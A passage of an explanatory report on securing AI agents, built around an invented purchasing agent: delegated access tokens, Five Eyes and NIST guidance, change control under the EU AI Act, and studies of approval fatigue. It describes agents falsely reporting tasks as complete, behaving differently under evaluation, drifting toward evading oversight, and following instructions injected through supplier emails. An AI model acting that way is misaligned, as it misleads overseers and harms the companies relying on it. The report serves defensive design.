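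The agencies illustrate this with a customer support agent. Its owner adds another company's scheduling component without a thorough review and grants it broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the stored permission and can reach account functions that should require a new check each time. Because nothing separates the agent from the other agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

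They therefore recommend checking identity and authorisation at every request, with one central service deciding whether to allow it. Before each privileged call, the agent should also supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity. The company should also require proof that the agent is running the expected code, although that proof does not cover what the agent has since stored in its memory.

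Software can make such checks quickly. At a twentieth of a second each, checking all 600 of the purchasing agent's daily actions would take thirty seconds, compared with ten hours for a person. But a frequent check is useful only if it tests the right thing. If the service checks only whether the purchasing agent may pay invoices, the result at 10:06 is the same as at 8:00. It needs to check whether the agent may pay this amount to this supplier, given that the supplier was added six minutes earlier. Even then, the service checks each action separately, so it could miss the leaked price list, where the harm comes from a combination of actions.

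### The Five Eyes advice

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced the guidance on 1 May. In its notice, CISA (2026) puts first the advice to manage agents within an organisation's existing security framework. The guidance gives the reason: agents are IT systems and face most of the usual threats. The main recommendations are these:

| Area | What the agencies recommend |
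|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Consider whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the process could go altogether |
| Identity | Give each agent its own keys, keep a register of agents, and refuse any agent or key that is not on it |
| Permissions | Grant the minimum, issue credentials for high-impact actions only when needed, and let them expire after the task |
| Delegation | Forbid agents to change their own privileges, and record who granted what to whom |
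| Structure | Separate roles such as planning, reading and acting, isolate high-risk agents, and allow only approved tools and versions |
| Inputs | Filter for hidden instructions, weigh how far to trust each source, and check what tools send back |
| Testing | Attack the agent in a closed environment, and test whether it can get round its safeguards |
| Introduction | Start with little access and autonomy, extend both in stages, and be ready to reverse |
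| Human control | Let people decide which actions need approval, and require it where an error would be costly or hard to undo |
| Operation | Monitor the agent's internal steps as well as its outputs, limit its use of resources, and have it stop and ask when unsure |
| Responsibility | Name who owns the risk and who is legally accountable |

Much of this is familiar from managing staff accounts. The rules on delegation and on separate roles for reading and acting are more specific to agents, and both would have helped in the procurement scenario. With separate roles, the agent that read the attacker's message would not have had permission to approve a payment.

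As a broader limit, the agencies say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also want mechanisms to stop an agent approved for such tasks from drifting into riskier ones. Applied strictly, the limit would probably allow the purchasing company's agent to do most of the reading and drafting and the 60 small orders, but rule out the 15 larger orders and payments and the 5 setup changes. It might also keep the agent away from suppliers' bank details, which are sensitive even if the agent only reads them.

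This limit is hard to reconcile with how organisations use agents. The guidance itself opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. Five months later, the NSA and CISA, which co-wrote the guidance, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with NIST. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, and may also apply to companies that deploy them. The earlier advice against running such agents doesn't help organisations that already do.

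The guidance is also inconsistent. It recommends approval by several agents and a human for high-stakes actions, and special credentials for high-impact ones, but an organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would hardly need these measures. Another objection is that the alternative to an agent is seldom free of risk, since a tired clerk can also pay a forged invoice.

There is still a good case for starting with the limit. The agencies are cautious because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are immature, and they ask organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour until these improve. An organisation that begins with printer paper can discover that its agent trusts the parcel tracker before the mistake costs €9,400. But the limit is too blunt to be permanent, because one agent can do both harmless and dangerous things. Applying it to each action and permission would keep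 most of the protection and give some guidance to the many companies whose agents already do more than low-risk work.

### Whose login does the agent use?

A company can give an agent access in three ways. The simplest is to let it use its owner's login. The agent can then do everything the owner can do, including things the task doesn't need, and other systems cannot tell the two apart. NIST calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts but notes that it has become common. An agent that runs on the owner's laptop under the owner's user account creates the same problem, even if nobody has typed in a password.

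The second way is to give the agent its own identity. The log then shows that the agent acted, but not for whom. If the agent serves ten buyers, its account also needs enough access for all ten. This creates another confused deputy, because a junior buyer might use the agent to do something that only the head of purchasing may do.

The third is delegated access, with a short-lived token that names both the user and the agent. A token is a digital pass that one system issues and others accept. It might work like this:

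1. Maria logs in and asks the agent to restock printer paper.
2. The company's identity server issues a signed token. It states that the purchasing agent, acting for Maria, may order office supplies for up to €600 in the next fifteen minutes.
3. The agent shows the token to the ordering system.
4. The ordering system checks the signature, the time and the amount, and whether both Maria and the agent have permission for such an order.
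5. It places the order and records both names.

Checking both permissions protects against the confused deputy. If an intern who may only look at supplier records asks the same agent to place an order, the order fails because the token identifies the intern, even though the agent could have placed it for Maria.

Most of the technology exists. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one application use another without handing over a password, has an extension that can record who is acting for whom. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry details such as an amount. SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity. NIST recommends building on standards like these and giving each agent its own credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

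Tokens also need protection, because anyone who holds an ordinary bearer token can use it. NIST warns that companies often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who steals Maria's token has fifteen minutes to use it, whereas a stolen permanent key works until somebody notices the theft. Some protocols also tie a token to a key, and whoever uses the token must prove they hold that key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

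One of three remaining problems is tracking authority through a chain of agents. If Maria's agent starts a second agent, which calls a third, the ordering system should still be able to trace the authority back to Maria, and that authority should not have grown along the way. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, considers delegated tokens workable for a single step but notes that NIST treats longer chains as an open question. A draft specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the original authority along the chain and narrow it as it passes down.

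An agent may also work overnight, when no user has asked for anything. A token can then name only the person responsible for the agent. Bradshaw sensibly recommends a named sponsor and a bounded mandate for every agent, but the sponsor's name on an order means only that they are accountable for it, not that they requested it.

The last problem is that outside websites may block an agent that identifies itself but admit one that poses as its user. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions pointed out to NIST that bot detection mainly tries to block automation and does not check whether a person authorised it. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents until the secure method is also the easy one.

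NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without reading, so having the agent ask Maria whenever it needs new access may not be the safest approach. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim gives in. An agent that can ask Maria questions can also ask for her password and then impersonate her again.

### Where NIST's work on agents stands

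NIST has published a good deal about agents in 2026, but no finished standard for their identity or permissions. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February and took comments until 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* from Identiverse. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the responses. Its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still lists the project as soliciting comments, and it has not yet published a draft project description. NIST's August blog post and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), are part of the same effort.

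The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which it will build in its laboratories from commercial products. The guide will first cover agents that a company runs on its own systems, such as those that help office staff, analyse security data or deploy software. The initial project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a stranger's agent that places orders on a supplier's website.

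The other strand concerns SP 800-53. An overlay is a ready-made selection of its controls, adjusted for a particular kind of system, with extra guidance on how to apply them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a notice from August 2025, announced overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and systems of several agents. More than a year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page still lists both as proposed use cases. The only published outline, from January 2026, is for the overlay on predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. NIST renamed the project in October, following the executive order on the term "super intelligence".

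SP 800-53 still applies to AI agents, but without an overlay each organisation has to decide for itself how to apply AC-5 or AC-6 to them, and two auditors may disagree about the result. The US government has the same difficulty with its own AI agents. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

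Security specialists see the gap as serious. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked permission frameworks for agents as the third most important need in AI security, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information on incidents. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, as the paper discloses, but the ranking came from the people interviewed. NIST's forthcoming output will not be binding on companies, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects it to matter because NIST's frameworks often shape procurement requirements and supervisors' expectations.

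### Why two agents are weaker than two people

The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several AI agents approve actions of moderate stakes, and that a human also approve high-stakes actions. Approval by several agents looks like a much cheaper form of dual authorisation, but its value depends on whether the agents make different mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty payments. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss the same payments, together they still miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, the joint miss rate is p² + r × p(1 − p), where p is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical.

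At the invented company, the agent makes 15 larger orders and payments a day, or 3,750 in a year of 250 working days. If 2% are faulty, that makes 75 a year:

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Fewer than 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | About 4 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | About 6 |
| 1 | 10% | 7 or 8 |

Two copies of the same model are likely to be near the bottom of the table. They were trained on the same data, so if they read the same invoice with similar instructions, a forgery that gets past one will probably get past the other. A criminal can exploit this by rewording an invoice until one copy accepts it, and then expect the second to accept it too. Agents that trust each other are also more likely to fail together. The agencies describe how one agent's invented output can pass to others that accept it as true, and Chu warns that one compromised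 agent can spread its instructions through a whole group.

People make correlated mistakes as well. Two managers with the same training may overlook the same trick, and the second often signs because the first has. But they have different memories and separate careers to protect, and one may have spoken to the supplier last week. NIST suggests rotating human approvers, but rotation doesn't help when the approvers are copies of one model, because the replacement has the same blind spots.

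A second agent can still be worth having, because at a correlation of 0.5 it nearly halves the number of missed faults, and boredom doesn't make its checks less careful. A company can lower the correlation by using a model from another developer and by giving the second agent the original invoice and delivery record instead of the first agent's summary. Models from different developers may share much of their training data, though, so the company should measure how often both agents miss the same planted fault before relying on this estimate.

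For some faults, an ordinary program is a better second reviewer than another model. A rule that compares the account number on an invoice with the one on file will stop every payment where they differ, however persuasive the invoice is. The rule catches nothing else, but its errors are mostly independent of the agent's.

### Accounts for the purchasing agent

The company could replace its single agent account with three, each for a separate agent:

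| Account | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read emails and supplier websites, draft messages | Order or pay |
| Buyer | Order up to €1,000 from approved suppliers | Read outside emails, add suppliers or pay |
| Payer | Prepare payments to bank accounts on file | Release payments or change bank details |

No account can change its own permissions. Larger orders go to Maria as drafts, and her manager releases the payments. A thief who obtains the reader's token can read correspondence but cannot spend money.

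But if the reader gives the buyer a free-text summary, the summary can include an instruction hidden in a supplier's email. The reader should therefore pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the supplier's number, product code, quantity and price, which the ordering software can compare with the catalogue. A false price can still get through, but there is no field for an instruction to change a bank account.

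Changes to a supplier's bank details are rare, and a wrong one is expensive, so they are well suited to two-person approval. One person phones the supplier on a number the company already had, and the other checks the new details and enters them. With three changes a month and ten minutes per person for each change, this takes an hour of staff time a month.

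## Change control when the agent alters its own way of working

Separate accounts and two-person checks protect the company only until somebody changes them. Change control is an organisation's procedure for deciding who may alter a system, and how. The purchasing agent makes five changes a day to its own setup. Ordinary change control can handle some of these, but it was designed for engineers who release an update every week or two, rather than for a program that rewrites its own notes.

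### How ordinary change control works

Suppose an engineer wants to connect the company's ordering software to a new wholesaler. The usual steps are these:

1. The engineer files a request that describes the change and the reason for it.
2. Someone works out what else the change could affect, such as which data the wholesaler will receive.
3. A person other than the engineer approves or refuses it. In larger organisations this is often a change board that meets every week.
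4. The engineer tests the change on a copy of the system.
5. An authorised person releases it to the live system, with a way to undo it.
6. The company keeps a record of the change, the decision and the test.

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, covers most of this in three controls. CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, review and then approve or reject each proposed change of those types, and keep records. CM-4 requires an analysis of the security and privacy effects before the change goes live. CM-5 restricts who can make changes. NIST includes CM-4 and CM-5 in all three baselines but leaves CM-3 out of the one for low-impact systems, so an organisation on that baseline must analyse a change but need not have anyone approve it.

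PCI DSS requirement 6.5.1 includes similar steps: a description of the change and the reason for it, its security impact, approval by authorised parties, testing, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails.

Neither CM-3 nor 6.5.1 states that the approver must be someone other than the author. In SP 800-53 that rule comes from separation of duties (AC-5), and in PCI DSS it comes from a requirement on manual reviews of custom code (6.2.3.1). The omission rarely causes trouble with engineers, because an auditor would object if they approved their own work. But a company could list an agent's account as an authorised party and let it approve its own requests. The company's procedure should explicitly prohibit this.

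### Which of the agent's changes the rules cover

An agent can change its approach within a task or between tasks, or it can change its own code, settings or permissions. Change control fits that last kind of change best. If the purchasing agent requests a €1,500 limit instead of €1,000, the request can go through the same six steps as an engineer's. CM-5 gives the company a reason to block the agent's account from making the change itself.

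Changes within a task mostly fall outside change control, and they should, because they leave the agent's tools and instructions as they were. The exception is new software packages, which agents and tools can load while they run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies list this among the risks of outside components. If the agent installs a package to read an unusual invoice, it has changed the system during an ordinary job without a change request.

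The largest gap in change control is the agent's memory. Suppose the agent stores a note that the paper wholesaler's invoices always match its deliveries, so it need not compare them. From then on, it pays those invoices without checking them. If an engineer had deleted the same check from the payment software, the company would have required a request, an analysis and an approval. The note needs none of these, because the company treats memory as data, like an address book.

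Leaving stored data out of change control is sensible for a conventional program. A new address changes where a parcel goes but not the steps the program follows. An agent reads its memory as text, alongside its instructions, so a note can work like an instruction. CM-3 allows a company to control changes to memory, since the company chooses which types of change to control. But a company that copied its list from older systems has probably left memory off it. PCI DSS also requires a tool that detects unauthorised changes to critical files and compares the files at least once a week (11.5.2). A memory store changes all day, so the company will be tempted to exclude it to avoid constant alarms.

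Whether a person must review a note should depend on its format. Sending every note to a board would be impractical, since most record things like the warehouse's closing time. The agent may fill in fixed fields by itself, such as a delivery's date or how many days late it was. A free-text note counts as a change to the agent's instructions, and the agent cannot use it in later tasks until a person has read it. Fixed fields can still do harm, as the joiner's two "late" deliveries did, so the company also needs to monitor outcomes.

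Some changes come from outside the company. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a vendor replacing the language model in a recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Because the customer didn't make the change, its change board has nothing to approve. A contract can require the vendor to give notice and to let the customer stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

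### When a change creates a new system under EU law

Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the EU market, it must carry out a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. A substantial modification makes that assessment out of date. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and the change has one of two effects:

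- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements
- it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system

The system then needs a new assessment, even if the current deployer keeps using it and nobody sells it again, according to the text of the Act on myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. None of this applies to the purchasing agent while it only buys supplies, but from December 2027 it will apply to the agent that screens job applicants.

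The AI Act borrowed the concept from EU product law. The Official Journal of the European Union (2022) carries the Commission's non-binding guide to that law, known as the Blue Guide, which has a three-part test for software. An update substantially modifies a product if:

1. it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee
2. the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen, because of the update
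3. someone makes the product available on the market or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service

All three conditions must hold. An update that cannot affect compliance may count as maintenance, like replacing a worn part. Article 3(23) is wider in one respect, because it covers an unforeseen change of purpose even if the risk stays the same.

Applied to the recruitment agent, the two tests might give these results:

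| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor closes a security hole and results stay the same | Probably not | Maintenance |
| The agent moves its shortlist cut-off within a range the provider assessed | Probably not | Foreseen |
| The agent starts to score applicants' video recordings | Probably | New function with new risks |
| The company uses the agent to rank staff for promotion | Probably | New purpose |
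| The agent's memory slowly comes to favour applicants from one college | Probably, at some point | Bias affects compliance, but no single change caused it |

The promotion and video examples are based on a CERRE case in which a retailer makes both changes at once and also feeds in performance reviews and attendance data. CERRE finds milder versions harder to judge. In one, the HR department only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets interviews without changing any code. An agent that adjusts its own settings would raise the same difficulty far more often.

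Under the Blue Guide, a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, but whoever makes the change must show which parts of the documentation still apply. For a new video function, the provider would have to test the scoring of recordings but could probably rely on its earlier tests of the emergency stop.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, treats security fixes more leniently. According to Prighter's *Recital 39*, which reproduces part of that law, an update that only lowers the cybersecurity risk and does not change the product's purpose is not a substantial modification. The same reasoning is riskier under the AI Act, which also covers accuracy and bias. If a security fix stops the recruitment agent from opening attachments, the agent may miss every forklift licence sent as a separate file.

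The last row of the table is the difficult one. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide's test was designed for discrete updates, whereas an agent's behaviour can shift continuously. They also ask whether anyone makes a product "available" again when the same installation merely behaves differently. Article 43(4) largely answers the second question for high-risk AI, since it requires a new assessment even when the system never changes hands. The first problem remains because the gradually developing preference for one college has no release date, so nobody knows when to ask whether the system is still the one the provider assessed.

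Small changes can also add up. If the agent raises its cut-off by one point a week, it goes from 70 to 85 in fifteen weeks, and no single step looks important. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. CERRE would otherwise leave routine updates alone, which suits software companies, and some of its members, including Apple and Microsoft, gave the project support or input. The recommendation is still sound, and a company can follow it by comparing the agent with the last version somebody assessed instead of with last week's. The rules may also change, since the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists the product framework behind the Blue Guide among the laws the Commission planned to review in 2026.

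### Planned change and drift

Nannini and colleagues sort changes in an agent's behaviour into three cases.

*Anticipated adaptation* includes choosing tools from a documented list, learning within a session and looking up documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it and assessed its risks.

*Continued learning* means the agent updates its underlying model after release, for example by training on users' corrections. Unless the initial assessment covered these updates, they may be a substantial modification.

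*Emergent drift* is change that nobody planned. The agent finds new ways to combine its tools, builds up memory that changes how it acts, takes on tasks outside its documented use, or develops ways to get around human oversight.

The same memory can belong to the first case or the last, depending on what the provider wrote down beforehand. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can, and CERRE calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice. But a statement that "the agent learns from experience" should not be enough. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance" that the provider determined in advance and documented, so the provider must predict the results as well as the method. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed those changes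 during the conformity assessment.

Nannini and colleagues conclude from the third case that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot comply with the Act. A provider has to show that the system stays within the assessed limits. A provider that cannot detect a departure from those limits cannot show this, and so fails the duties on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release. The paper describes these duties as already binding, but it was written before the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

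As worded, the conclusion is hard to dispute, because a provider that can't trace the drift can hardly document it. It is less clear how many agents the conclusion applies to. A provider may not be able to explain why its agent now reads CVs in a different order, but may still be able to show that the rankings are as accurate as before, for women as well as men. The test in Article 3(23) depends on whether the change affects compliance, and an odd new routine with the same results may not. This defence is limited because a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation, and good average results do not explain an individual rejection.

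To rebut the conclusion for its own agent, a provider would probably need to show two things. The first is that it can restore the agent's tools, memory and instructions from any past date, rerun old cases and get the same results apart from normal variation. The second is that when outsiders plant changes in the agent's memory and settings without warning the staff who monitor it, the staff catch nearly all of the changes before many people are affected.

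*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to measure how much a modified model differs from the original. One is to test both and compare their behaviour. The other is to estimate the difference from the modification itself, for instance from the computing power used for retraining. The estimate is usually faster and cheaper, but it doesn't work for changes to an agent's memory, because writing a note involves no retraining. The provider has to run enough tests to measure the effect of those changes.

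Suppose the provider reruns 400 old applications. A language model's output varies from run to run, so even an unchanged agent gives a different result for about 3% of them, or 12. A month later, 30 results differ. If the variations are independent, the number of different results has a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 3.4, so 30 is more than five standard deviations above the expected number and almost certainly not due to chance. With only 40 applications, the same change would raise the number from about 1 to 3. An unchanged agent would produce 3 or more about 12% of the time, so the provider could not tell whether the agent had changed.

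The evidence on whether monitoring works is mixed. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath, which found that drift in groups of agents is measurable but grows unevenly, in ways that current monitoring is not designed to detect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. A fixed test on the first Monday of the month could therefore be falsely reassuring. Mixing the old applications in with live ones would be better, with outgoing emails switched off for the test cases.

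### Approving changes before they happen

The best existing answer to frequent change comes from medicine. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised two years later, divides the plan into three parts:

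- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, and whether they will happen automatically or by hand.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will manage the data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

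For example, the maker of software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan could allow release only if the new version finds at least 95% of strokes in a set of scans it has never seen. If it finds 93%, the old version stays in use. If the maker also wants the software to detect tumours, it has to go back to the FDA, because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

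People still approve changes under such a plan, but they approve a type of change and a test instead of each update. Article 43(4) of the AI Act allows something similar for systems that keep learning. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, whereas under the Act the provider of a recruitment agent normally carries out its own conformity assessment, so a careless provider could approve an inadequate plan.

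A good plan can also miss effects on other systems. In a hospital example from CERRE, one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and two others use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthetic and the other to set off ward alarms. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as the plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The ward alarms, which relied on the old scores, may get worse even though nobody has changed them. An agent that passes its results to other agents can cause the same problem, so its plan should include tests of whatever depends on those results.

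A provider can list only some of an agent's changes in advance. The stroke software changes when its maker retrains it, so the maker knows what to expect, but the purchasing agent changes in response to whatever suppliers send it. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put limits in advance on how a given amount of further training will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. They were writing about retraining general-purpose models, but memory poses a similar difficulty because a provider cannot test notes the agent has not yet written.

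A company can get round this by allowing only the changes on a list. It cannot predict every note the agent might write, but it can list the fields the agent may fill in and the values it will accept. This makes the agent less flexible. It might work out that a supplier's deliveries are always late in school holidays, but have nowhere to store that until somebody adds a field.

This works for an agent with a narrow job. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems have no initial conformity assessment to compare later changes against. The owner of an agent for "any office task" would first have to decide what normal work looks like, and might find that it differs in every department.

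### A procedure for the purchasing agent

The company should store a numbered version of the agent's tools, memory, instructions and permissions, along with the name and version of the language model. Every order should include the version number in force at the time. If a supplier complains in June about an order from March, staff can then see what the agent had in its memory when it placed the order. The agent must not be able to edit the stored versions.

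The next step is to define an approved range for each item:

| Item | The agent may change by itself | A person must review |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Install a security patch for a listed tool, after automatic tests | Any new tool or supplier connection |
| Memory | Fill in fixed fields with plausible values | Any note in free text |
| Instructions | Set reorder quantities between 10 and 50 boxes | Any other wording |
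| Permissions | Give up access it no longer needs | Restoring that access |

Software can detect many departures exactly by comparing the agent's current setup with the approved version before each job. It refuses to start the job if the two differ outside the allowed range. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing the agent's goals in this way, and using cryptographic checks to confirm that nobody has altered its task definitions or constraints. Changes in the agent's behavior need a statistical check, such as rerunning a few hundred old orders each month.

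When something has changed outside the range, the company has to choose between rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, and reassessment.

- *If the change is harmful or nobody authorised it*, roll back first and investigate afterwards.
- *If the change looks useful*, keep it switched off until someone has assessed it.
- *If the agent behaves differently but its recorded setup is the same*, a rollback won't help. The cause may be the vendor's model or the incoming data, so the company should pause the affected tasks and reassess the agent.

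For a high-risk system, the provider must also decide whether the change was a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues want a documented procedure for this decision, as well as snapshots of the agent's state, continuous monitoring, and predefined thresholds that trigger a reassessment.

Rolling an agent back to an earlier state does not cancel the orders it has placed since then, so someone has to review them. A rollback can also bring back outdated facts. Suppose a supplier changes banks on 10 March, two people confirm the new account, and on 20 March the company restores the agent's memory from 1 March. If the account number was in that memory, the next payment goes to the old account. Bank details and open orders therefore belong in an ordinary database that the agent can read and a rollback does not change.

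### A hundred changes a month

Suppose an agent proposes five changes to its setup each working day, and a change board decides 10 a week. After a year of 50 five-day weeks, the agent has proposed 1,250 changes and the board has decided 500. The remaining 750 would take the board another 75 weeks. Long before the year ends, the board will have started to approve changes without reading them, or somebody will have let the agent bypass it.

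To keep up, the company has to keep at least 60 of every 100 changes away from the board. It might sort them like this:

| Class | Changes per month | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved | 65 | Delivery dates, reorder quantities within the range, tested patches | Software checks the range, makes the change and records it |
| Reviewed | 30 | New supplier connections, free-text notes, new wording in the instructions | The board decides, and the old version stays in force until then |
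| Forbidden | 5 | Raising its own spending limit, switching off a check, editing the log | Software blocks the attempt and alerts a person |

The board now reviews 30 changes a month and has room for 10 more, which it will need when a vendor releases a new model. If three people spend fifteen minutes on each change, 30 changes take 22.5 hours of staff time a month, compared with 75 hours for all 100. The agent can't make a forbidden change or propose it to the board, but the finance director can still raise the spending limit through the company's ordinary procedure.

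The agent must not sort its own changes, because it could describe a new instruction as a mere preference. Software should sort each change by which file or field it alters, whatever the agent calls it. The same software should record the changes, because agents have reported tasks as complete when the system's actual state showed otherwise, in cases that Nannini and colleagues cite.

Pre-approved changes that are harmless individually can also be expensive in combination. Suppose the agent may set the size of a paper order, from 10 to 50 boxes, and its frequency, from monthly to weekly. If it goes from 20 boxes a month to 50 boxes a week, both settings are within their ranges, but at €20 a box the company's spending rises from €400 a month to €4,000 every four weeks. The FDA's impact assessment, which covers changes in combination, should in theory catch this. The company could also limit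 the total to, say, 60 boxes a month and send anything above that to the board.

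## Choosing which actions need approval, and testing whether reviewers catch errors

The change board and the manager who releases payments protect the company only if they notice when something is wrong. Research on automation suggests that people in such jobs often don't, and experiments with AI agents in 2026 measured how much reviewers miss. A company therefore has to decide which actions deserve a reviewer's attention and test whether the reviewer catches problems.

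### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and do less checking of one's own. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a manager pays a duplicate invoice that the agent didn't flag. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it, as when the manager approves the agent's choice of supplier even though the supplier's expired certificate is open on the screen.

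Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some leave the final decision to an official, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that the evidence supports none of these approaches. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In studies, automation bias (the tendency to defer to automated advice) persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the advice, and explanations sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. People also reject good advice, so a reviewer who disagrees more often is not necessarily better. US judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention.

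Green also objects that having a human overseer makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to have the public review that evidence.

Much of this research concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Purchasing errors are often easier to verify, because a reviewer can compare a bank account number with the one on file. Some evidence also favours oversight. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web designs, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often avoided the tricks by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, and they paid less attention to the rest of the page.

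### How people use approval prompts

Coding agents provide the best data on approvals because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs programs on a developer's computer, originally asked before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The company attributes the high acceptance rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

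A high approval rate does not prove inattention, though. If 2% of actions are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all actions, one who catches 60% of the faults approves 98.8%, and one who catches 20% approves 99.6%. These rates are so close that a company could hardly use them to tell the reviewers apart. Review time is more informative, since a reviewer who approves an invoice in four seconds cannot have compared it with the delivery record.

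Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

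Experienced users may also supervise differently. Anthropic's study of its users, which appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people gradually let the agent run with fewer approvals but interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. In Baum and Laux's terms, they were moving from a gate to a switch. That may be sensible for code, which a developer can usually restore, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

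Software that learns from approvals could infer preferences from those given without careful review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. If the purchasing software treated fifty quick approvals as a standing preference, it might stop requesting approval for a type of payment that nobody had properly checked.

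### How many faults reviewers catch

The largest of the 2026 experiments is Anthropic's. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

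Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to replace these prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and they might have been more careful with their employer's database. But the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a subtle fault would probably have been harder to catch.

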